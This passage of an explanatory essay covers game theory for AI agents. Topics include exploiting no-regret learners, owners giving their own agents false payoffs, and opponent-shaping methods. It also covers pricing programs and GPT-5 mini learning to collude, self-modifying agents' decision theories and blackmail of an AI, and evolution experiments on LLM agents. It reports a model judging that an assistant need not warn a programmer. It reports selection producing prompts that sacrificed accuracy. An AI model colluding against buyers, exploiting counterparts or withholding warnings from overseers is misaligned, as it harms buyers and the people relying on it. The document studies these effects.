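Many standard learning algorithms are guaranteed, over a long series of rounds, to do almost as well per round as the best single action would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. The shortfall is the algorithm's regret, and computer scientists call an algorithm no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

The no-regret guarantee takes the opponent's moves as given. Defection is always the best reply in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a no-regret learner that plays the game repeatedly must end up defecting in almost every round. It does so even against a tit-for-tat player, with whom steady cooperation would have earned it 2 per round instead of 1.

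In hawk-dove, a learner facing an opponent that always plays hawk gets 0 for playing dove and −1 for playing hawk. The learner settles on dove, and the opponent gets 4. In one-shot games, bullies gained only from partners who could recognise them, but a learner yields after enough experience, so a bully doesn't need to reveal its disposition beforehand.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that this advantage is general. A game's Stackelberg value is the most a player could get by announcing an action, or a random mix of actions, if the other player then chose a best reply. In hawk-dove, this value is 4. Under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round without announcing anything.

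The leader can get more against some learners. Multiplicative weights, one of the most common no-regret algorithms, favours whichever action would have earned the most so far. The table lists the leader's payoff first and the learner's second, in a game adapted from Deng and colleagues.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
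| Leader plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the leader plays top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. The learner settles on left, which has a total of 5 by then, compared with 0 for right and −500 for middle. The leader then switches to bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so after about five rounds its total drops below 0 and the learner moves to right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its total doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. The leader therefore gets 2 per round for nearly half the game, or about 1 per round overall.

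The learner ends with about 0 and has no regret, because playing any single action throughout would have earned it no more than 0. A stricter standard, no swap regret, also requires that the learner could not have earned more by replacing every use of one action with another. This learner does not meet that standard, since playing middle whenever it played right would have earned it nearly 500.

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. The same limit applies if the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum. In hawk-dove the limit is 4, which doesn't protect the learner from a bully.

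*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that it can be computationally hard for a leader to find the best way to exploit a particular learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example where a leader facing two learners instead of one gets less than the Stackelberg value.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) examines which algorithm a learner's owner should choose when an opponent with unknown goals will study it and respond. The paper treats an algorithm as a menu of possible average outcomes. The owner commits to an algorithm, and the opponent picks the outcome it likes best from that menu. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well for its owner against every opponent and clearly better against some.

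In many games, another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights and its close relatives. No algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm, and all no-swap-regret algorithms offer opponents the same menu of outcomes. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends these results to games with more complicated strategies, using a suitable version of swap regret.

But infinitely many other algorithms are also undominated, so there is no single best choice. An owner may even want an algorithm that others can manipulate. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner can be manipulated, because this allows outcomes that a stricter learner would rule out.

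### Giving one's own agent false payoffs

If learners respond to what they experience, an owner can influence a rival's agent by changing the payoffs its own agent maximises. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study a meta-game in which each owner tells a no-regret agent what payoffs to maximise, and the agents then play for their owners. An honest report may not be the owner's best choice. The agent will use it to do as well as it can against the rival, but the rival's behaviour depends on what the agent does.

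In their example, two firms sell the same good, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both owners report this cost to their agents, each earns 1/36. If one owner reports 3/8 instead, that owner's agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first owner's profit rises to 1/32. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both owners report 2/5 and each earns 1/50.

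This is the same trap as the managers' contracts, except that the rival no longer has to know about the contract. In the earlier example, a contract that rewarded revenue earned the owner 112 if the rival knew about it and 91 if it didn't. A rival that learns will discover that producing less is more profitable and cut its output from 10 units to 8, which leaves the first firm with 112. Unusual preferences that lose their advantage when they are secret can therefore regain it through repeated play against a learner.

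The agent in this example has substantial regret when measured by the owner's true payoffs. With the rival making 8 units, the agent would have earned 121 by making 11 units instead of 14. But if it pursued that higher profit, the rival would raise its output again, and profits would return to 100.

False reports don't always make owners worse off. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, the first owner gets 2 when both report honestly. Both owners do better in the equilibrium of the meta-game, where they get nearly 3 and 4. In games like matching pennies, where the players have opposed interests, each owner can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but in equilibrium both get exactly what they would have got by reporting honestly.

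Kolumbus and Nisan also found that learning agents reverse the usual incentives in auctions. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is normally best, but owners gain by misreporting to their agents what the item is worth to them. When the winner pays its own bid, people normally bid less than their true value, but owners do best by telling their agents the truth.

### Steering what a rival learns

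An agent can also take the rival's learning into account as it learns. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let θ be the agent's behaviour, φ the opponent's, V the agent's payoff and W the opponent's. A naive learner changes θ in the direction that raises V while φ stays as it is. LOLA adds a second term, so that θ changes in proportion to

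∂V/∂θ + β·(∂V/∂φ)·(∂²W/∂θ∂φ).

The last factor is how much a change in θ alters the direction in which the opponent learns, and ∂V/∂φ is how much the agent gains or loses when the opponent's φ changes. β is the size of the opponent's learning step. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping.

In the effort game, k is positive if an agent's effort helps its partner and negative if it harms the partner. For an agent with effort a, the second term is βk²a, which always pushes the agent to work harder. With m = 1 and β = 1/2, the agents earn these payoffs once they stop changing.

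| The two learners | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both naive | 0.4444 each | 0.1600 each |
| One shaper, one naive | 0.4464 for the shaper, 0.4605 for the naive learner | 0.1607 for the shaper, 0.1543 for the naive learner |
| Both shapers | 0.4628 each | 0.1551 each |

In both games, shaping is the better choice whatever the partner does. Two shapers earn more than two naive learners when effort helps the partner, but less when it harms the partner. The shapers care only about their own payoffs, but they behave much like the altruists and spiteful agents that evolved in the same game. Shaping is therefore no more inherently cooperative than commitment.

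LOLA requires the opponent's payoffs, learning rule and current behaviour, which an AI agent would seldom know. Later methods relaxed some of these requirements. M-FOS treats a series of matches as one larger game in which each move is the agent's whole policy for the next match. In simple games, however, its standard version still takes the opponent's policy as input.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to find an update rule instead of deriving one. After each 20-round match, their system, DUOS, gives a neural network a record of the agent's own experience, including how often each situation arose, what the opponent did in it and what the agent earned. The network then raises or lowers the agent's odds of cooperating in each situation.

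Training adjusts the network to maximise the agent's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. At first, the agent faces copies of itself 40% of the time and naive learners another 40%. The rest of its opponents almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Lee and colleagues later add opponents trained to exploit the rule.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used for the extortioners above, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated about half the time at first. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. At those rates the naive learner can't average more than about 0.63 per round, although it could get at least 1 by always defecting. The extortioner in the earlier example left its partner with 1.91.

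Exploitation this severe seems to depend on the shaper changing its policy during the game. When Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final policy unchanged from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. A naive learner adjusts to the policy it has just faced, so a shaper can reward cooperation for a while and then stop.

DUOS plays differently against its copies. They cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end, and DUOS agents from separate training runs also learned to cooperate with each other. This resembles the agent that plays hawk against others and dove with its own type. If naive learners mostly end up defecting against each other, for a payoff of 1 each, selection should favour DUOS over them whatever its share of the population.

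Whether shapers cooperate with one another appears to depend on which learners they trained with. M-FOS did poorly against copies of itself after training against naive learners, but reached almost full cooperation when it also trained with other M-FOS learners. In Chicken, M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER kept driving straight. DUOS didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed.

DUOS came first on average among the four methods that played all five games. It had the highest score in the prisoner's dilemma even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because the tournament scored each agent on its own payoff, not on its lead over its opponent. DUOS did less well in a more complex game in which agents move around a grid collecting coins. The discovered rule there was practically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, and DUOS came third of five.

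### Choosing an algorithm that colludes

Sellers face a version of this choice when they pick software to set their prices. Earlier research had shown that two pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, but only after training together for more than a million rounds with identical settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether sellers would choose such programs if they faced an unfamiliar rival for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

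In the meta-game, each seller chooses a meta-strategy, which consists of a starting policy and a rule for changing it during play. The starting policy can be random or one of three trained types. The first type colludes little, the second colludes with its training partner but is easy to exploit, and the third colludes even with a rival that plays a best reply to it.

To fill in the payoff table, Luo and colleagues drew one policy for each meta-strategy and had every pair play from 100 random starting points. They repeated this with 40 sets of draws and never paired policies that had trained together. They measured collusion by the sellers' profits, on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly).

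The first tests used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in each situation. When both sellers had unit costs of 1, there was one equilibrium in which both started from a collusive but exploitable policy and changed it quickly, which led to about 70% collusion. Another equilibrium mixed in policies that were harder to exploit and led to about 50% collusion.

Collusion largely disappeared when one seller had lower costs. The lower-cost seller did best with a less collusive policy that it hardly changed, since it could gain more by undercutting its rival. An earlier study found 76% collusion between sellers with even more unequal costs, but it assumed that both used the same settings. The difference suggests that some apparent collusion results from that assumption.

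A Q-learner's initial estimates act like beliefs about its rival. High estimates correspond to expecting collusion, and low estimates to expecting competition. If both sellers start with high estimates, each can risk a policy that adapts quickly towards collusion but is open to exploitation. If both start with low estimates, the equilibrium shifts towards robust policies, and the sellers collude less.

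When sellers could choose between optimistic and fairly pessimistic estimates, only robust policies with the pessimistic estimates remained in equilibrium. The optimistic, exploitable policy had the highest average payoff if every rival policy was equally likely, but it did worse against the policies that rivals would choose. A seller that tested policies against a random sample of rivals could therefore pick the wrong one.

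The UCB algorithm, which favours prices that have done well or that it has seldom tried, colluded more than Q-learning, but its policies were easier to exploit. Even a Q-learner with a random starting policy did well enough against UCB to enter the equilibrium once sellers could choose it.

For language models, the meta-strategies were combinations of instructions and price histories. Luo and colleagues compared six of them using GPT-5 mini, a small model, over 50 rounds with four possible prices. Two were equilibria, and both led to nearly full collusion. One paired a history of play against tit for tat with an instruction to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had a history of play against a Q-learner that colluded robustly, but no strategic advice. Without a history or advice, the model usually set the competitive price unless it started from high prices.

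These are equilibria only among the options in each table. A seller might do better with a program that Luo and colleagues didn't include, as the UCB sellers could.

### What buyers lose

All these payoff tables leave out the buyers. When the two firms in the earlier example compete, they make 20 units in total, the price is 20 and their combined profit is 200. If they collude, they make 15 units, the price is 25 and the profit is 225. Buyers lose 87.5, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up, which is more than three times the sellers' gain of 25.

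The owners who deceive their own agents have the opposite effect. In the same market, they would raise total output to 24 units and lower the price to 16, so sellers would lose 56 and buyers would gain 88.

A team learner in this market would aim for the highest total payoff and a fair division of it, but it would count only the two sellers' payoffs. The rule that lets agents avoid mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma would therefore lead the two sellers to charge the monopoly price.

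Regulators can't easily prove such collusion when the programs never communicate. Luo and colleagues suggest checking how much the programs change after deployment. Pairs that had trained together could reach more than 80% collusion with little or no further adjustment, so high prices between programs that barely adapt may be a sign of earlier coordination.

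## Which decision theory would a self-modifying agent end up with?

The main decision theories, which are ways of working out what would follow from each option, usually lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when someone has predicted the agent's choice, or when the agent meets a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that copying is normal for software.

### What counts as depending on a choice

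The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice cannot change what is in the box. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so a causal agent takes both.

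Evidential decision theory counts everything that a choice is evidence for. If the predictor is right with probability q, an agent can expect q·$1,000,000 from taking one box and (1 − q)·$1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. Taking one box is better when q is above 50.05%. At q = 99%, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third view. They treat a choice as the output of a mathematical function, and they count everything that depends on that output, wherever it is computed, as a consequence of the choice. A good predictor has a working model of the agent that gives the same answer the agent does, much as two calculators give the same sum. An agent that follows this theory therefore takes one box.

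The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure. A causal agent treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, so two causal copies get 1 each. Evidential and functional agents compare both cooperating with both defecting, so they cooperate and get 2 each. An evidential agent will also cooperate with an imperfect copy if the probability q that both make the same move is above 80%, since the expected payoff is 2q for cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) for defecting.

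Evidential and functional agents differ in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke because the choice doesn't affect the lesion and the lesion doesn't contain a model of the agent. Some defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent who notices its craving already has this evidence, so smoking adds none.

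### How a causal agent rewrites itself

Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that a predictor will scan its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. Editing its code on Monday would change what the predictor reads and so causally affect her prediction. Under causal decision theory, the agent can therefore expect $990,000 if it rewrites itself to take one box and $11,000 if it doesn't, so it makes the edit.

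Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent's code on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can change that scan. By the same reasoning, editing itself to take one box would only cost the agent $1,000, so it doesn't make the edit. The predictor expected this and left the box empty.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that follows causal decision theory and knows that someone will copy it and that it will then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, it rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the edit and each will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it can edit itself only after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged and both copies defect, because each treats the other's decision about editing as independent of its own. The agent's goals are the same in both cases, but only an edit made before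 the copying can causally affect both players.

Writers on decision theory use the name "Son of CDT" for the agent that results when a causal decision theory (CDT) agent modifies itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this agent as acting as if it controls anything that is both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its own creation.

| Situation | Causal agent | Son of CDT | Evidential agent | Functional agent |
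|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan after the edit | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan before the edit | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Copy made after the edit | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Copy made before the edit | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | smokes | refrains | smokes |

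Son of CDT therefore follows neither evidential nor functional decision theory, and further edits won't make it adopt either. It judges each later edit from the standpoint it had when it made the first. From that standpoint, taking one box after a scan that predates the first edit would only lose it $1,000, so it has no reason to remove the exception for those scans. Any successors it builds inherit the same cutoff date.

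The date could matter in practice because old versions of software survive. Anyone who kept a model's original weights could use them to predict what its descendants would do, but the descendants would ignore those predictions when choosing. Two systems that split from a common ancestor before either had edited itself would defect against each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They could still cooperate by showing each other their current code, as FairBots do, because each system's edit would then cause the other's response.

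### Would the other theories leave themselves unchanged?

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that evidential theory doesn't recommend itself either. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who reads minds well will take it to town only if he expects it to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once an evidential agent is in town, it knows it is safe, so refusing to pay is no longer evidence that it will die. It would therefore keep the money, and a driver who foresees this leaves it in the desert.

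If the agent thinks about such drivers before it meets one, it will rewrite itself to pay. If its life is worth $1,000,000, the edit gains it $999,000. The new agent's behavior again depends on when the edit was made. It follows the plan that looked best given what the old agent knew at that time, and it does not set aside evidence the old agent already had.

A functional agent pays the driver without modifying itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such agents don't need binding commitments, because they can adopt the best disposition when they need it. But this holds only if others respond to what the agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could reward agents for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. A functional agent that expected a large enough reward for this would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with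 programs whose text matches its own, is a less contrived case, and a functional agent surrounded by CliqueBots would benefit from becoming one.

No decision theory is stable in every environment. Functional decision theory seems the most stable of the three when predictors respond only to an agent's choices, but this is hard to establish because the theory doesn't fully specify when two systems compute the same function. Two calculators clearly do, but it is much less clear whether two language models do if they agree on most questions and differ on some.

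### Blackmail

An agent that others can predict may also attract threats. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system that has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict its behavior perfectly from its source code. She has a virus that, if released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is confident that the system will pay.

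Once the virus is out, paying costs the system $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million. A causal agent would pay, so the researcher releases the virus. An evidential agent that has already seen the virus compares the same two losses and also pays. The researcher never makes the demand of an agent that would refuse.

A causal agent can protect itself by editing its code, but only before the researcher obtains it. Once she has the original code, the agent reasons that an edit can't change her prediction, and that making itself refuse her demand would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. If it were sure that she would attack anyway, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the edit. A functional agent assumes that the researcher's model of it will reach the same conclusion it does, so it resolves to refuse, and she doesn't attack.

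Refusal protects an agent only from blackmailers who predict its response before deciding whether to threaten it. Suppose a share u of the blackmailers who would threaten a paying agent would also threaten a refusing one. For each blackmailer who would threaten a paying agent, an agent that pays loses $100 million and one that refuses loses u·$150 million on average, so refusing is better when u is below two-thirds. Blackmailers who make threats regardless of the predicted response also lose $150 million each time an agent refuses, so selection should make them rarer where refusal is common.

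But blackmailers can also choose their decision procedures. If they commit to attacking regardless of how they predict their victims will respond, the victims do better to pay. If the victims commit first to refusing, the blackmailers do better to stay away. This is again a race to commit, and functional decision theory doesn't determine who wins.

### What selection by payoff rewards

Selection favors the types of agents with higher average payoffs, whether or not their choices cause those payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, agents that take one box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000, so one-boxers spread, whatever reasoning led them to take one box.

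The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1994 that when agents tend to meet others of their own type, a type's average payoff is the expected payoff conditional on acting as that type does. An evidential agent calculates the value of an option in the same way, so this tendency pushes selection towards the choices that evidential decision theory recommends.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for language models. They consider an agent that, when deciding whether to switch strategies, expects a similar agent to make the same switch with probability b. With two players, this agent maximises the same formula as *homo moralis*, with b in place of the assortativity s. An agent that reasons about its similarity to others will therefore act in the way selection would favour if its estimate of b matches the assortativity it faces.

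But selection doesn't always favour evidential decision theory. Suppose half of all agents have the smoking lesion, whatever their decision procedure, and the lesion gives cancer to 99% of its carriers, while 1% of everyone else gets it. Agents that always refrain average $500,000 and agents that always smoke average $501,000, so smoking spreads. The result changes if the lesion and the procedure are inherited together. A lineage of smokers that all carry the lesion averages $11,000, and a lineage of refrainers without it averages $990,000. Selection then favours refraining, even though refraining doesn't prevent cancer. Something similar could happen to AI models if one batch of training data gave some of them both a harmless habit and an unrelated fault.

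If such inheritance is rare, the winning agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as functional decision theory recommends. Son of CDT does the same whenever predictors use the agent's current code, so selection can distinguish it from functional agents only where scans or copies made before the agent modified itself affect the outcome.

Functional agents can also lose to causal ones, because selection rewards relative payoff and functional agents maximise their own. Suppose a share r of the population are functional agents, the rest are causal agents who always defect, and nobody can recognise anyone else's type. If functional agents choose without randomising, each earns 2r if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate once r passes one half. At r = 0.6 they earn 1.2 each, while the causal agents earn 0.6·4 + 0.4·1 = 2.8. The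 causal agents therefore multiply until cooperation is no longer worthwhile. Similarly, if a dominant language model told all its clients to cooperate, those who could switch to another model would do so.

### Gauthier's and Danielson's agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser, provided others could read its disposition well enough.

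Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other encounters both defect. If constrained maximisers are a share r of the population, they average 1 + rp − (1 − r)q with the payoffs used here, and straightforward maximisers average 1 + 3rq. The constrained ones do better if

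p/q > 3 + (1 − r)/r.

When constrained agents are half the population, they must recognise each other more than four times as often as they are fooled. When they are a tenth of it, the ratio must exceed 12. If nearly everyone is constrained and they always recognise one another, the rate at which they are fooled, q, must be below one-third. This requires a detection rate above two-thirds, the same threshold that cooperators needed earlier.

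In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson turned such dispositions into computer programs that could examine each other before playing. He found that Gauthier's agent scored lower than it could have, because it cooperated even with partners who would have cooperated unconditionally. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits those partners and cooperates only when its partner's cooperation depends on it, much as PrudentBot does.

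Many causal decision theorists are unimpressed by such victories. In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce argued that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, agents who take both boxes get as much as they can once the predictor has denied them the million, while agents who take one box get the million but pass up another $1,000 they could have had. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, however it reaches its decision, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

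This dispute about what is rational doesn't affect which agents spread, but the objection does raise the empirical question of how often the environment rewards being predictable in this way. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gains $979,000 over one that takes both when the predictor has modelled it, and loses $1,000 when the contents have nothing to do with it. It therefore does better on average if the predictor has modelled it in roughly one case in a thousand. The threshold is higher in the prisoner's dilemma, where, as before, a cooperator among defectors must meet its own kind more than half the time.

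### How training can decide the matter

An AI system can behave as if it had a decision theory even if nobody wrote one into it. Oesterheld studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, which could be a person or a reward function. The overseer needs a way to estimate how well things went, so the system contains two decision theories, the agent's and the overseer's. Which one prevails depends on when the overseer gives the score.

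In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, suppose an overseer scores the agent's choice. If the overseer counts the money first, the score depends on what was in the box, so the agent's own theory determines its choice. If the overseer never sees the money, it has to estimate the amount from the agent's action. An evidential overseer then gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so even a causal agent takes one box, since its action causes the score. A causal overseer who thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an evidential agent takes both. Developers who want the overseer's theory to determine the agent's choice should therefore score actions before seeing their results, though this makes the scores less accurate.

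*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action from experience. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box. Taking one box yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. At any given p, the agent finds that taking both yields 5 more, so it does so more often and p falls. It ends up with 5 per round, whereas always taking one box would yield 10.

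Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is the best available given that it follows the policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the Nash equilibria, so these learners can't settle on cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against themselves. In some problems they never settle on a policy. By contrast, learners that assign values to whole policies converge on the policy that is best by evidential standards. Max Albert and Ronald Heiner reached a result of this kind for Newcomb's problem in 2001, using the indirect evolutionary approach.

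Self-driving cars already face a mild form of the problem. Suppose a car randomly chooses careful or aggressive driving each day. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving looks safe and not much slower. Once people know the cars are careful, they cut them off. The value of a careful action therefore depends on the policy behind it, which testing single actions doesn't measure.

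Training of this sort can also change what a language model says about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

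If 8 of the 16 attempts cooperate, each cooperator averages (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07 and each defector averages 16/15 = 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, although the group would score highest if everyone cooperated. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as correct. On questions about its attitudes, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and 2 switched the other way.

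The experiment's designers chose an artificial setting that made the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. They suggest that developers could avoid it by rewarding a team of agents for its total score. One commenter on the post argued that commercial pressure would push agents only as far as Son of CDT, since a company gains from agents that coordinate but not from agents that reason well about old predictions. Another thought that training for cooperation would instead push models towards evidential or functional decision theory, because their training data already describes those alternatives. The second argument seems stronger for today's language models, and the first for a system that designs its successor from scratch.

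### What language models favour

The most systematic measurements come from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies. It has 407 questions that test whether a model understands the decision theories and 130 that test which one it prefers. Random guessing would score 40% on the first set, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right.

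More capable models tend to favour causal theory less. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found, as an earlier study had, that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential theory. When the Kimi researchers asked models directly which theory was correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional theory 100 times out of 100. An informal survey, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that all the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem.

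These answers may reflect what the models have read more than how they decide. One explanation suggested in the survey is that online writers on decision theory, such as members of the forum LessWrong, favour taking one box. Some of the benchmark's questions also measure things other than a preference between decision theories. Emery Cooper, one of the benchmark's developers, gives the example of a question about an AI assistant that notices a program will produce an agent with causal leanings. Opus 4.7 said the assistant need not warn the programmer. The benchmark counts this as a causal answer, but a model could give it without preferring causal decision theory.

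Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices rather than their opinions. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often arguing causally that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 7 of 10 trials, and never cooperated at higher similarities. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

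In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated usually justified it by their own payoff and seldom by the players' combined payoff. As the stated similarity between the players rose, they increasingly argued that the other player would reason as they did. Most assumed that a player who didn't match their choice would defect.

But these models are easy to mislead about similarity. Three cooperated at least sometimes when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were pure noise. Models that judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An exploiter could imitate a cooperative model's reasoning and then defect. A functional agent needs to know whether its partner's choice depends on the same reasoning as its own, and similar-sounding reasoning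 isn't enough to show that.

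## Do AI agents in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

According to the models discussed so far, exploiters should do badly when agents meet often and can respond to one another's behaviour, but well when agents meet once or can't tell who did what. Since 2024, researchers have tested such predictions on populations of language-model agents. In a typical experiment, the agents play a game, the researchers copy the best earners or have other agents imitate them, and the cycle repeats.

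If the population becomes more cooperative, selection is only one possible cause. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma and may play tit for tat because people have praised it for decades. The prompt may also include instructions on how to behave.

### Separating selection from rewriting

An early experiment shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play 12 rounds of a game in which a donor can give resources to a recipient, who receives twice the amount. No agent met the same partner twice. A donor could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents in each generation survived, and six new agents wrote strategies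 after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous and grew much richer in three of their five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little on average, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This is consistent with a threshold like the one in the stag hunt, where cooperation spreads only if it starts out common enough, but five runs are too few to establish one.

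Selection may not explain the trend. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Each model may tend to shift strategies in that direction when it rewrites them, regardless of selection, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the payment rules and never learned how they had done, so they could not plan for selection.

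Every answer, right or wrong, earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer also lost the agent 500 units, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, errors had no penalty, but the agent lost 1 unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word). In the control, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and randomly chosen survivors supplied the prompts.

Average accuracy over ten runs of each condition rose from 37% to 94% in the first market, fell from 37% to 10% in the second, and rose from 38% to 67% in the control. The control's rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the first market's, so a study without a control could have greatly overstated the effect of selection. The fall to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy rose in the control. Prompts in the second market came to include lines such as "Silence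 is mandatory", and the agents stopped working through the sums.

Accuracy fell in the second market, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because selection favored short answers, which are less accurate. Selection could likewise make a disposition such as generosity more or less common if it were correlated with something the market rewards. But these agents never interacted, so the experiment can't show which dispositions win when an agent's payoff depends on what others do.

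### Pairs that meet many times

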